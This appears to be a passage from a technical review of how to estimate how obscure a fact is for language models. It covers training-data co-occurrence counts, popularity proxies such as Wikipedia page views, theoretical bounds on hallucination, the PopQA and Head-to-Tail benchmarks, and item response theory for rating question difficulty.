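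The comparison may overstate how well entity linking works on most web text, because Wikipedia's hyperlinks contributed the most and most web text has nothing as reliable. It may also underrate entity linking because the judge saw only a short stretch of text around each mention, and often couldn't tell who "his" or "the team" referred to. Entity linking is also slow. Tagging Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end chips, and at that rate the 5 trillion tokens in infini-gram would take about 19 years.

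Errors in string search distort a difficulty scale most for rare items. A hundred false matches would make an obscure band called Rain look well documented, but would barely change the count for London. String search is therefore most reliable for long, distinctive names, and evaluators who use it should read a sample of the matches for the rarest items.

Even a count that finds every mention may not be the best measure of what a model can learn. Gottesman and colleagues checked how often training passages named both the subject and the answer explicitly, rather than using a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president". Among facts with more than 10 mentions, those their largest model got right had a slightly higher share of explicit mentions, and the gap was wider above 1,000 mentions. A plausible reason is that questions use names, so a passage that says "he" helps only if the model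 connects "he" to the right person. This is a correlation, and it disappears for facts with 1 to 10 mentions, where all the mentions were explicit whether or not the model answered correctly. Still, it suggests that a count could reasonably give less weight to indirect mentions.

### Turning counts into a scale

Even within one question, a single very large count can dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues list counts for five sequences from their question about the *Communist Manifesto*, ranging from about 4,600 for "21, 1848" to 1.6 million for "Manifesto". The largest count makes up 94% of the total, so the average depends almost entirely on it.

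The usual remedy is a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the count by the same number. Kandpal and colleagues grouped their questions into those with 1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on, and left out groups with fewer than 500 questions. BLOOM's accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% over three of these tenfold steps, or roughly 10 percentage points per step.

Zero has no logarithm, so the evaluator needs a rule for facts with no matches. The table shows where three common rules place different counts on a base-10 log scale.

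| Rule | Count of 0 | Count of 1 | Count of 10 | Count of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard zeros | left out | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Add 1 to every count | 0 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 3.00 |
| Add 0.00000001 to every count | −8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Kandpal and colleagues discarded zeros because they thought these were probably linking errors. This is reasonable for TriviaQA, but in a test of obscure facts it could remove the items the test is meant to measure. In one of their two scoring methods, Zhang and colleagues added a tiny constant instead. On a log scale, this makes the gap between zero occurrences and one as large as the gap between one and 100 million. The size of the constant doesn't affect a rank correlation on single counts, since zeros come last either way, but it can dominate an average or a fitted line. It seems best to report zeros separately, because a zero can mean either that the fact is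 absent or that the search missed it.

### Does more text cause better recall?

A correlation between counts and accuracy could have another cause, such as questions about rare facts being harder for other reasons. As one check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people's accuracy on Natural Questions and found that it was highest for the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. The people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so this shows that the questions about rare facts weren't harder to understand, but not that people knew the answers.

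The second check was an experiment. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a corpus called C4. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any chosen question, which was about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. On the chosen questions, the second model did much worse than the first when the subject and answer had originally appeared together in many documents. There was little difference on rare facts, because the first model had rarely answered those questions correctly either.

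This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, at least for common facts. The evidence is weaker because the second model also had 30% less training, and because deleting whole documents removes a lot of related information. It also shows little about rare facts, since accuracy on them was already too low to fall much.

They estimated from the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic, because Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly all the rare facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, though the two studies define rare facts differently.

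### Why facts seen only once matter

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with rare facts. It starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's work. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 mentions of facts, and 2,000 of the facts appear exactly once. The estimate is that about 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%, of future mentions will be of facts that the corpus doesn't contain.

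We can see why by removing one mention from the corpus at random and treating it as the next one to arrive. Its fact will be absent from the remaining 9,999 mentions only if it appeared just once, and the chance of that is 20%. The estimate applies to mentions and doesn't give the number of unseen facts.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. Their argument applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated here if the statements it generates with a given probability make up the right share of real text. If 20% of future mentions will be of unseen facts, a calibrated model has to spend about 20% of its output on statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and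 nearly all the plausible ones are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be hallucination. In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ *N*₁/*n* − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, *N*₁ the number of facts that appear exactly once, *F* the number of true facts and *H* the number of plausible falsehoods. The proof relies on several assumptions:

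- Each document contains at most one fact, and the training data contains no errors.
- The documents are independent samples from one unchanging source.
- The facts are arbitrary, like what someone had for lunch, so no rule reveals which unseen statements are true. Arithmetic doesn't qualify.
- Unseen statements are all about equally likely to be true.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

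The third term can make the bound useless. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays the term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a version that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as an answer. The corresponding term for birthdays is then about half a percentage point. If 20% of a billion training examples are about people whose birthday appears only once, a calibrated model would give false birthdays at least 19% of the time. They also describe a method that comes close to this minimum, so the bound can't be raised by much.

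Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice. Kalai and colleagues show that the first stage of training tends to produce it, because a model that gives too much probability to a group of statements predicts better when that probability is reduced. Later training can undo this. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" isn't calibrated, and it never hallucinates. The bound therefore doesn't mean that the chatbots people use have to hallucinate.

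Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, put the same idea more simply. Hallucination depends on how often a model produces statements that weren't in its training data, whether or not the model is calibrated. In the original work, one version of the bound weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Their bound doesn't weaken, so more data alone won't stop a model from hallucinating as long as it keeps producing new statements of this arbitrary kind.

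Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how many facts appeared only once. They trained simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then trained small language models on invented biographies. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving under ordinary training. The repetition had mostly made the model more likely to generate facts it had already learned, which is useful for free writing but wouldn't help it answer a question about a fact it hadn't learned. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and only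 early repetition reduced it.

The theory gives a reason for errors on facts seen once or never, but it doesn't explain why Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising between 10 and 10,000 documents. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate facts that appear several times, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of such errors. Badhe and colleagues describe another possible cause. Each mention of a fact changes the model's parameters slightly, and when mentions are rare, training on more common material can overwrite the change. The theory's bound is an average over a whole type of fact, so it can't rank individual questions by difficulty.

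The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true also fails for many facts. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes. They found that training on more examples that each appeared once led to more correct answers that weren't in the training data. Those fields have patterns that a model can learn, and trivia has some too. For example, a person's name is often a good clue to their nationality. The answer to a question can therefore be easy to guess even if its co-occurrence count is zero.

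### What a count leaves out

A thousand copies of one press release add as much to a count as a thousand separate articles. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, so the press release may appear only once in the data the model is trained on, and a count on the original corpus would be far too high. A count can also be too low if a model is trained on the same corpus several times, as some of Gottesman and colleagues' models were. Models may also learn more from varied wording than from exact repetition, but the experiments above don't separate the two effects.

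The order of training also matters. Gottesman and colleagues tested one model at regular intervals and found that it forgot some facts after learning them, including 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. It also learned 8% of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times. The best period for learning came later for questions about countries than for questions about religion. A model can therefore be much more likely to know one fact than another at the end of training, even if both appeared equally often.

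Paraphrase and translation make counts too low. A passage can convey a fact without using either entity's name, and even a good entity linker will miss some of these passages. Kandpal and colleagues counted only English text for BLOOM, which was also trained on many other languages. A Finnish painter might have hundreds of pages in Finnish and almost none in English, and the count wouldn't show whether the model can use what it read in Finnish to answer in English. Badhe and colleagues add that models often split words from less common languages into many small tokens, which makes text in those languages harder to learn from, so a model may learn less from a mention in one language than from a mention in another.

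Developers also train models on text written by other models. Such text can restate a rare fact many times without appearing in any public corpus, so a fact that looks obscure on the web may be common in the training data.

Later training stages are the hardest to account for because they change what a model does with its knowledge. Gottesman and colleagues' counts cover only the first stage, and commercial models go through several more. According to Badhe and colleagues, later training can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. Two models with the same first-stage training text could therefore fail the same question in different ways, one by inventing an answer and the other by abstaining, and counting facts in that text would not reveal the difference.

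## What can stand in for training data that is not public?

The developers of most leading models keep their training text private, so outsiders cannot count what is in it. Counting is a large job even when the text is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo, a family of fully open models. This took 16 powerful computers a week and about 100 terabytes of storage. Looking up how many people read a Wikipedia page takes seconds and is free, so most evaluators use popularity as a proxy and hope that it rises and falls with how often a subject appears in the training text.

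### What each proxy measures

Several proxies come from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Wikidata is a large, public, volunteer-edited example. An entity's degree is the number of triples it appears in, and its in-degree is the number in which it is the object. Each person recorded as born in Florence adds one to Florence's in-degree.

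| Proxy | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Public attention | Many people may read about something that few have written about |
| Number of Wikipedia language editions | Breadth of coverage | A two-line article counts as much as a long one |
| Degree in a knowledge graph | How many recorded relations involve the entity | Bulk imports and gaps in the records change the count |
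| Citations, ratings or votes | Attention from scholars, readers or film fans | The numbers aren't comparable between papers, books and films |
| Counts from an open corpus | Exposure in similar text | The private corpus may contain different text |

Counts from an open corpus are the closest substitute for how often a model saw a fact in training. Kandpal and colleagues' counts agreed well across public corpora, but outsiders cannot check whether a company's private corpus, which may include licensed books and text written by other models, would give the same ranking of questions.

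The graph-based proxies depend on who filled in the graph. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found more than 426,000 rivers in Wikidata, but only about 41,000 had an English Wikipedia page. They suspect that many of these entries were imported in bulk from another database. The number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on an entity is harder to inflate this way, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.50 between the log of this number and how well models recognised entities.

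Evaluators can also combine proxies. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines seven figures for each entity, including page views, the length of its Wikipedia page and the number of references in Wikidata. It weights these by how well they predicted the answers of 34 models, and adds an estimate of how hard each type of entity and relation is. On questions held out of the fitting, estimated difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.40 with the models' scores, which is moderate given the work involved. The same models answered both sets of questions, so this test doesn't measure how well the estimate would work for a new model.

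### PopQA

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) made page views the standard proxy with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They turned Wikidata facts into questions using 16 templates, such as "Who was the director of [film]?", and measured each question's popularity by its subject's monthly page views. They deliberately ignored the answer's popularity so that a program could decide from the question alone whether to look something up.

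Mallen and colleagues did not set a fixed border between head and tail in PopQA. They plotted accuracy against page views on a log scale and looked separately at the 4,000 least popular questions. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of those 4,000, hardly more than the 15% that an open model with 6 billion parameters got right. Larger models did better mainly on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month. The researchers expected models of any practical size to make little progress on the long tail. Like Kandpal and colleagues' forecast, this now looks too pessimistic.

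The correlation between page views and correct answers was only about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for GPT-3. It also varied by relation. Questions about which country something is in showed no trend, and models did well on them even when the subject was obscure, probably because names reveal the answer. In EntityQuestions, an older set, some questions about capitals have the answer in the subject's name, such as "canton of Marseille-Belsunce". Many of these subjects are obscure, so questions about obscure subjects could be easier than questions about moderately popular ones.

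PopQA's tail is less obscure than it sounds. A random draw from Wikidata would consist mostly of little-known subjects, so Mallen and colleagues favoured better-known ones. They counted how often a subject's names occurred in an 800-megabyte sample of C4, and kept the fact only if this count *f* passed a random threshold:

*f* > exp(8*R* − 6), where *R* is a random number between 0 and 1

If *f* is a plain count, the rule keeps every subject that occurs at least eight times, three-quarters of those that occur once, and none of those with zero occurrences. The most obscure subjects therefore got into PopQA only if their names happened to match other text.

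### Head-to-Tail

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses 18,171 questions written from templates, covering films, books, academic research and general knowledge. As proxies for popularity, it uses votes on the film site IMDb, ratings on the book site Goodreads, citations for papers, and the number of works for computer scientists. For general knowledge, it uses the number of triples in DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia.

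They then sorted the entities by popularity and cut the list into three parts, each with a third of the total popularity. In their example, 12 entities have scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, which add up to 24. The head is the entity with a score of 8, the torso is the next three, and the tail is the eight with a score of 1. Cutting the list into three groups of four would instead have put the entities with scores of 8, 4, 2 and 2 together in the head. With real data, the three parts contain vastly different numbers of entities. The head of IMDb's titles is 767 out of about 7.5 million, and the tail is 99.94% of them.

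Sun and colleagues asked equal numbers of questions about each part and told the models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know. The table shows the results for two models as percentages of all questions.

| Model and outcome | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4, false | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4, unanswered | 36.3 | 46.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, correct | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |
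| Llama 2 70B, false | 30.3 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, unanswered | 53.5 | 53.8 | 55.4 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both knew less about obscure entities, but only GPT-4 abstained much more often when asked about them. False answers fell from 39% of GPT-4's failures (which include abstentions) on the most popular entities to 20% on the least popular, while for Llama 2 they rose from 36% to 41%. Lower popularity therefore predicted lower accuracy for both models, but more hallucination only for Llama 2.

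The head and tail labels are relative to each subject area, so they are hard to compare across areas. GPT-4 correctly answered 15.8% of the questions about head entities in academic research, but 16.9% of those about tail entities among books. A claim about accuracy "in the tail" therefore means little unless we know the kind of entity and the rule used to define the tail.

Ambiguous names are a further problem because they are more common among obscure entities. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 names shared by more than one river. PopQA includes the question "In what country is Pierre?", which refers to the capital of South Dakota, and GPT-3 answered France. Sun and colleagues added details such as publication years to their questions, which helps but isn't always enough. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck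 Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods. Some of the apparent effect of obscurity may therefore come from unclear questions.

### Do the proxies agree?

If all the proxies ranked entities in nearly the same order, it wouldn't matter much which one an evaluator chose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, compared three of them on 35,868 entities. The rank correlations were:

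- 0.351 between page views and how often the name occurs in Wikipedia's text
- 0.308 between in-degree and frequency in Wikipedia's text
- 0.235 between in-degree and page views

These correlations are low. If the measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions once ranked, a correlation of 0.351 means that page views and text frequency put two random entities in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The proxies agree better at the top. Eight of the ten most frequently mentioned entities were also in the top tenth by in-degree, and the United States came first on both measures.

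The real agreement may be higher, because the text frequencies came from a small sample of English Wikipedia, 200,000 articles with about 100 million tokens. In a sample of that size, a rare name may occur once, five times or not at all by chance, and the comparison left out entities with a zero on any measure. The name matching may also have missed some mentions, since it found ESPN only once even though many articles mention the sports broadcaster. The in-degrees partly reflect which facts a language model happened to produce, because the model proposed the facts in the graph and the researchers kept those that Wikidata confirmed.

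Other comparisons found more agreement among proxies, but the level varied with the kind of entity. Braslavski and colleagues report correlations above 0.7 among page views, incoming links and edits for English pages about rivers. The strongest correlation for cars was 0.73, between edits and page views, and for natural disasters it was 0.68, between incoming links and page views. They conclude that the proxies are "not interchangeable".

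None of these comparisons includes exposure in a model's actual training data, which the proxies are meant to replace. Mozafari and colleagues could include it because OLMo's data is public. They drew 5,000 random Wikidata entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) and counted how often their names appeared in the training text. From each type they kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. They also asked two OLMo models to judge the entities' popularity, either by scoring it from 0 to 1,000 or by picking the more popular of two entities. The table gives rank correlations with exposure, averaged over the five types.

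| Measure | All entities | Lowest exposure | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| OLMo 7B, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| OLMo 7B, comparisons | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| OLMo 32B, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| OLMo 32B, comparisons | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Page views correlate strongly with exposure in the first column, but much of this is due to how the entities were selected. The test used only a high-exposure group and a low-exposure group, leaving out the 4,600 entities in the middle of each type, where most of the difficult comparisons would be. A measure that always ranked the high-exposure group above the low-exposure group, but ordered the entities within each group at random, would have an expected correlation of 0.75, almost exactly the same as page views.

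The second column has the opposite bias. The 200 entities with the lowest counts are the bottom 4% of their type and probably differ little in exposure, so no measure could rank them well. Still, page views ranked them worse than the models' own estimates did, and the correlation was practically zero for people and places. Page views seem good enough to tell famous entities from obscure ones, but not to rank the obscure ones.

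### Asking the model how popular something is

The same table suggests that a model's judgments of popularity could serve as a proxy without any outside data. These judgments worked better than most of the difficulty ratings described earlier, perhaps because it's easier to notice that a name is unfamiliar than to predict whether you will get a fact about it right. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia. Their main analysis doesn't test this directly, because it compares both the judgments and page views with exposure but not with each other. In that analysis, the larger model's comparisons tracked exposure somewhat better than page views did.

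A related method estimates familiarity with a name without asking the model questions, by averaging the log probabilities it assigns to the name's tokens. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views across 22 models, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it could make an obscure film called *Black* seem familiar because the title is an ordinary word.

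Both methods are partly circular when the model being tested also rates popularity. If an entity was missing from the model's training data, the model will probably rate it as obscure, so the scale would partly measure the model's own knowledge. Using a different model to rate popularity reduces this problem, but then the scale reflects that model's training data.

### A study that found no link

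One large study seems to contradict the idea that popularity predicts accuracy. In *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned facts from DBpedia into statements and tested whether Llama 2 and Gemma models could tell true ones from false ones. They found no strong correlation between the models' performance and either degree or page views.

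They measured each fact's popularity by averaging the page views of its subject and its object, which could easily hide a link. Suppose a little-known musician with 200 page views was born in London, which has 300,000, and a famous writer with 100,000 was born in a village with 200. The averages are 150,100 and 50,100, so the fact about the musician's birthplace counts as about three times as popular as the one about the writer's. An average of raw page views mostly reflects whichever entity is more famous. In DBpedia this is often the object, since the most common relation is place of birth. Using the lower of the two figures would be more sensible, because a fact can't be mentioned more often than either of its entities.

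The test results also had little variation for popularity to explain. Llama 2 70B answered "I don't know" to 3,536 of 4,000 sample statements, and Llama 2 13B scored 0.959 out of 1 for correctness. When a model fails or passes nearly everything, no measure can correlate strongly with its results. Liu and colleagues also made false statements by swapping in random entities or relations, which must often have produced obvious nonsense. For most of the results, a small network predicted the models' answers from their activations. The study is therefore weak evidence against a link between popularity and recall, although popularity may well matter less for judging a statement than for producing an answer.

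### Famous subjects, obscure facts

Even a perfect measure of an entity's fame would not show how well known a particular fact about it is, because every famous entity has obscure facts. *Who tuned Einstein's piano?* is an extreme case, but ordinary facts also differ a lot in how well known they are. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared questions about capitals with questions about the year in which a university, museum, town or club was founded. Less than 1% of answers about capitals were wrong, compared with 37–47% of answers about founding years. The founding years of more prominent entities were only slightly better known. A town's name appears in weather reports, sports results and timetables, while its founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

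Exposure is probably only part of the reason. Many four-digit numbers are plausible years, so a model that doesn't abstain can easily invent one, whereas a country has few cities that could be its capital. Either way, the entity's popularity doesn't reflect the difference.

Another test shows that a subject's popularity, measured by page views, helps predict whether a model will answer correctly but leaves much unexplained. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Llama 3 8B hallucinated 95% of its answers about the least-viewed group of subjects and 48% of its answers about the most-viewed group, so even for popular subjects a false answer was nearly as likely as a true one.

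This weakness may grow as models improve. Robertson and colleagues asked models to describe an entity and include three specific facts. Llama 3.1 8B described the wrong entity, or something unrecognisable, in 44% of the answers it attempted. When it described the right entity, it got 52% of the facts wrong. For GPT-5, the figures were 8% and 24%. GPT-5 usually described the right entity, so most of its remaining errors were in the details, where the entity's popularity is less informative.

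Adding the popularity of the relation doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues sorted their general-knowledge questions by how many DBpedia facts used the same relation and found no consistent effect, since GPT-4 did better on common relations and ChatGPT on rare ones. A relation can be common overall and still be obscure for a particular entity. The frequency that matters is how often text connects this subject with this answer, and Gottesman and colleagues found that co-occurrence counts tracked their models' accuracy more closely than page views did. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is a co-occurrence count from an open corpus.

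### Dates and languages

Page views also depend on when people were reading. Wikipedia's public page-view service has no data from before July 2015, and a news event can multiply a page's readers within days. Braslavski and colleagues used views from 2024, and their head group for natural disasters includes both Hurricane Beryl, which struck that year, and the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. A model whose training data ended in 2023 would know a lot about Vesuvius and nothing about Beryl, but its failure on the hurricane would count as a failure on a well-known fact.

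Mozafari and colleagues avoided this by counting views only until the end of 2024, when OLMo's training data stops. They cite Greenland as a place whose popularity rose substantially afterwards. An evaluator can do the same for a closed model if its developer gives a cutoff date. When comparing several models, the safest choice is to end the window at the earliest cutoff and leave out anything that became known later. Automated visits can also distort view counts. Zhang and colleagues excluded them, while Liu and colleagues used totals that included them. If a page has only a handful of human readers a month, automated visits could decide its rank.

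Most of these studies use English Wikipedia, so their scales measure obscurity for English speakers. Robertson and colleagues warn that Wikidata also under-represents entities from outside the English-speaking world. In Braslavski and colleagues' data, only 88 of the 3,706 natural disasters with an English Wikipedia page were attributed to Africa. Among entities with pages, the ranking can differ greatly between languages. English and Chinese page views correlated at about 0.6 for rivers and cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. An earthquake with few English page views could therefore appear often in a model's training data if that data includes a lot of Chinese text.

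## How is difficulty inferred from the answers of many models?

An evaluator can give the questions to many models and record the results in a response matrix, usually with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for anything else.

The simplest difficulty score is an item's error rate, the share of models that fail it. But this rate depends on which models are tested. A 70% error rate among small models from 2023 indicates much less difficulty than the same rate among the leading models of 2026. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate item difficulty from model ability by placing both on one scale.

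### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest IRT model takes its name from Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. The probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

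The Rasch model is the special case in which *a* is 1 for every item. The table shows the chance of a correct answer to an item with a difficulty of 2.

| Ability of the model | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% |
| 4 | 88% | 98% |

With the higher discrimination, the chance of a correct answer rises more steeply with ability around the item's difficulty of 2, so a right or wrong answer is stronger evidence of whether a model's ability is above or below that level.

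### Fitting a model to the answers

At the start, nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a common way to find both:

1. Give each model a starting ability, for example based on its accuracy.
2. Keep the abilities fixed and find the difficulty and discrimination of each item that make the recorded answers most likely.
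3. Keep the items fixed and find the most likely ability for each model.
4. Reset the scale, for example so that the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 4 is necessary because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any probability. The zero point therefore has no meaning outside the group of models in the matrix.

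For the Rasch model, the most likely difficulty in step 2 is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and two of them pass an item. At a difficulty of −0.8, their chances of passing are 45%, 69% and 86%, which add up to 2, so the estimate is −0.8. If only one model had passed, the estimate would be 0.8.

Other methods follow the same logic but treat uncertainty differently. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) averages over the abilities each model might have instead of settling on one value in each round. Bayesian methods also start with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before the answers are taken into account.

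### What IRT adds to an error rate

The three-model example shows that an item's Rasch difficulty depends on how many models answered it correctly, not on which ones did. If every model has answered every item, the same model abilities are used to estimate each item's difficulty, so an item with fewer correct answers always gets a higher difficulty. The Rasch model then ranks the items exactly as their error rates do, so an evaluator who wants only a ranking can use the error rates without fitting the model.

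The difference between error rate and Rasch difficulty appears when answers are missing. Suppose one item is answered only by strong models, all with an ability of 2, another is answered only by weak models, all with an ability of −1, and 60% of each group passes. Both items have an error rate of 40%, but their Rasch difficulties are 1.6 and −1.4. These difficulties can be compared only if the two groups share some items or models, because otherwise we can't tell how much stronger the first group is.

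Gaps like these are common. Truong and colleagues combined results for 172 models on 22 sets of questions, and many of the models had not answered every set. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares IRT with plain averages on simulated data with missing answers. The simulated answers came from a two-parameter IRT model, so the results show that IRT works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether real tests meet those assumptions.

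IRT difficulty can also rank items differently from the error rate when discrimination varies. Suppose a model of average ability, 0, passes an item 30% of the time. If the item's discrimination, *a*, is 1, its difficulty is 0.85. If *a* is 0.2, its difficulty is 4.2, because the curve is so flat that only an extremely able model would pass half the time. Compare this flat item with one that has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 2. The average model passes the flat item 30% of the time and the other only 2% of the time, yet the flat item has the higher difficulty. The flat item is harder for a model with an ability of 3, which passes it 44% of the time and the other item 88% of the time.

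In the two-parameter model, *b* alone doesn't determine how likely a language model is to fail. A report on difficulty would be clearer if it gave the expected failure rate for a language model of a stated ability. Estimating the extra parameter also requires enough data. Truong and colleagues found that the two-parameter model predicted answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because they had too few language models.

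### Choosing questions to suit the model

Most work on IRT for language models aims to measure the models, and the item difficulties are a by-product. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on each of six question sets. They then tested other models adaptively, choosing each next question by how much it would reveal about the model's ability. The measure they used is Fisher information:

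information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

An item's information value is highest when its discrimination is high and the model has about an even chance of passing it. For a model with an ability of 1, an item with a difficulty of 2 has an information value of 0.20 if its discrimination is 1, and 0.42 if its discrimination is 2. For the same model, an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2 has a value of 1.

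The researchers applied this to saved versions of six models from different stages of their training. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the method used a fiftieth of the questions and gave steadier results than random selection. It also better predicted how the models would rank on a related test. Scoring by ability improved the predictions, while adaptive selection made the results steadier.

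This is good evidence that difficulties fitted to one group of models can help measure others. But adaptive testing doesn't suit a study of rare facts. A weak model would be asked few of the hardest questions, so its accuracy on them would be extrapolated from the formula instead of observed.

### How far to trust the estimates

The best evidence on the reliability of these difficulty estimates comes from *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026). Paquin and Jain fitted a two-parameter statistical model to about 14 million answers from 1,000 open-weight language models. They then split the language models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the questions' difficulties separately for each group. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

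The 1,000 entries contained only 869 distinct models, from only 50 combinations of base family and size. Many were versions of the same base model with different later training, so a random split puts closely related models in both groups. The high correlation shows that adding more models of the same kinds would hardly change the estimates. It is much weaker evidence that the estimates would hold for a new family with different training data.

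In a more informative comparison, Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulties once from 99 early models, such as Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2, and once from 606 later ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The correlation between the two sets of estimates fell to 0.832. Noise explains only a small part of the drop, since they estimate that the correlation would have been 0.967 if the underlying difficulties had matched perfectly. If the difficulties follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, two random items have the same order in both sets about 96% of the time at a correlation of 0.992, and about 81% of the time at 0.832.

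Among models matched by overall ability, 30% of the items were unusually easy or hard for Yi models compared with Llama models. The figure was 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. The same broad groups of questions would therefore probably be hard for a new family, but many individual items would be easier or harder than estimated. A direct test would leave out whole families, instead of random models, when estimating difficulty.

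The number of independent models limits how precisely each item's difficulty can be estimated. In the best case for the Rasch model, where all the abilities are known and equal to the item's difficulty, the standard error is 2 divided by the square root of the number of language models. That is 0.06 for 1,000 models, 0.28 for 50 and 0.58 for 12. If 1,000 related models carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the true standard error is more than four times the one calculated for 1,000. Takayama and Shimizu add that asking the same model again reduces random variation in its answers but doesn't supply a new test-taker.

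Some studies estimate many parameters from very few models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used 12 models to estimate four parameters for each of 41,871 items, including 3,000 short factual questions from Chinese SimpleQA. The parameters were difficulty, discrimination, the chance of guessing correctly, and the highest success rate that even a very able model could reach. Twelve right-or-wrong answers per item provide very little information for estimating four parameters. They report that the estimates were stable, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 for difficulty when they refitted the method on random subsets of the items. But the same 12 models answered every subset, so this doesn't test whether the estimates would hold with 12 different models.

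### Items that no model solves

The most obscure facts in a test are often the ones that every model gets wrong. The Rasch model has no finite best estimate of difficulty for such an item, because raising the difficulty always makes failure by every model slightly more likely. Truong and colleagues remove items on which all the models gave the same result. This is reasonable for comparing models, since these items don't distinguish between them, but it would remove many of the most obscure facts from a scale of obscurity.

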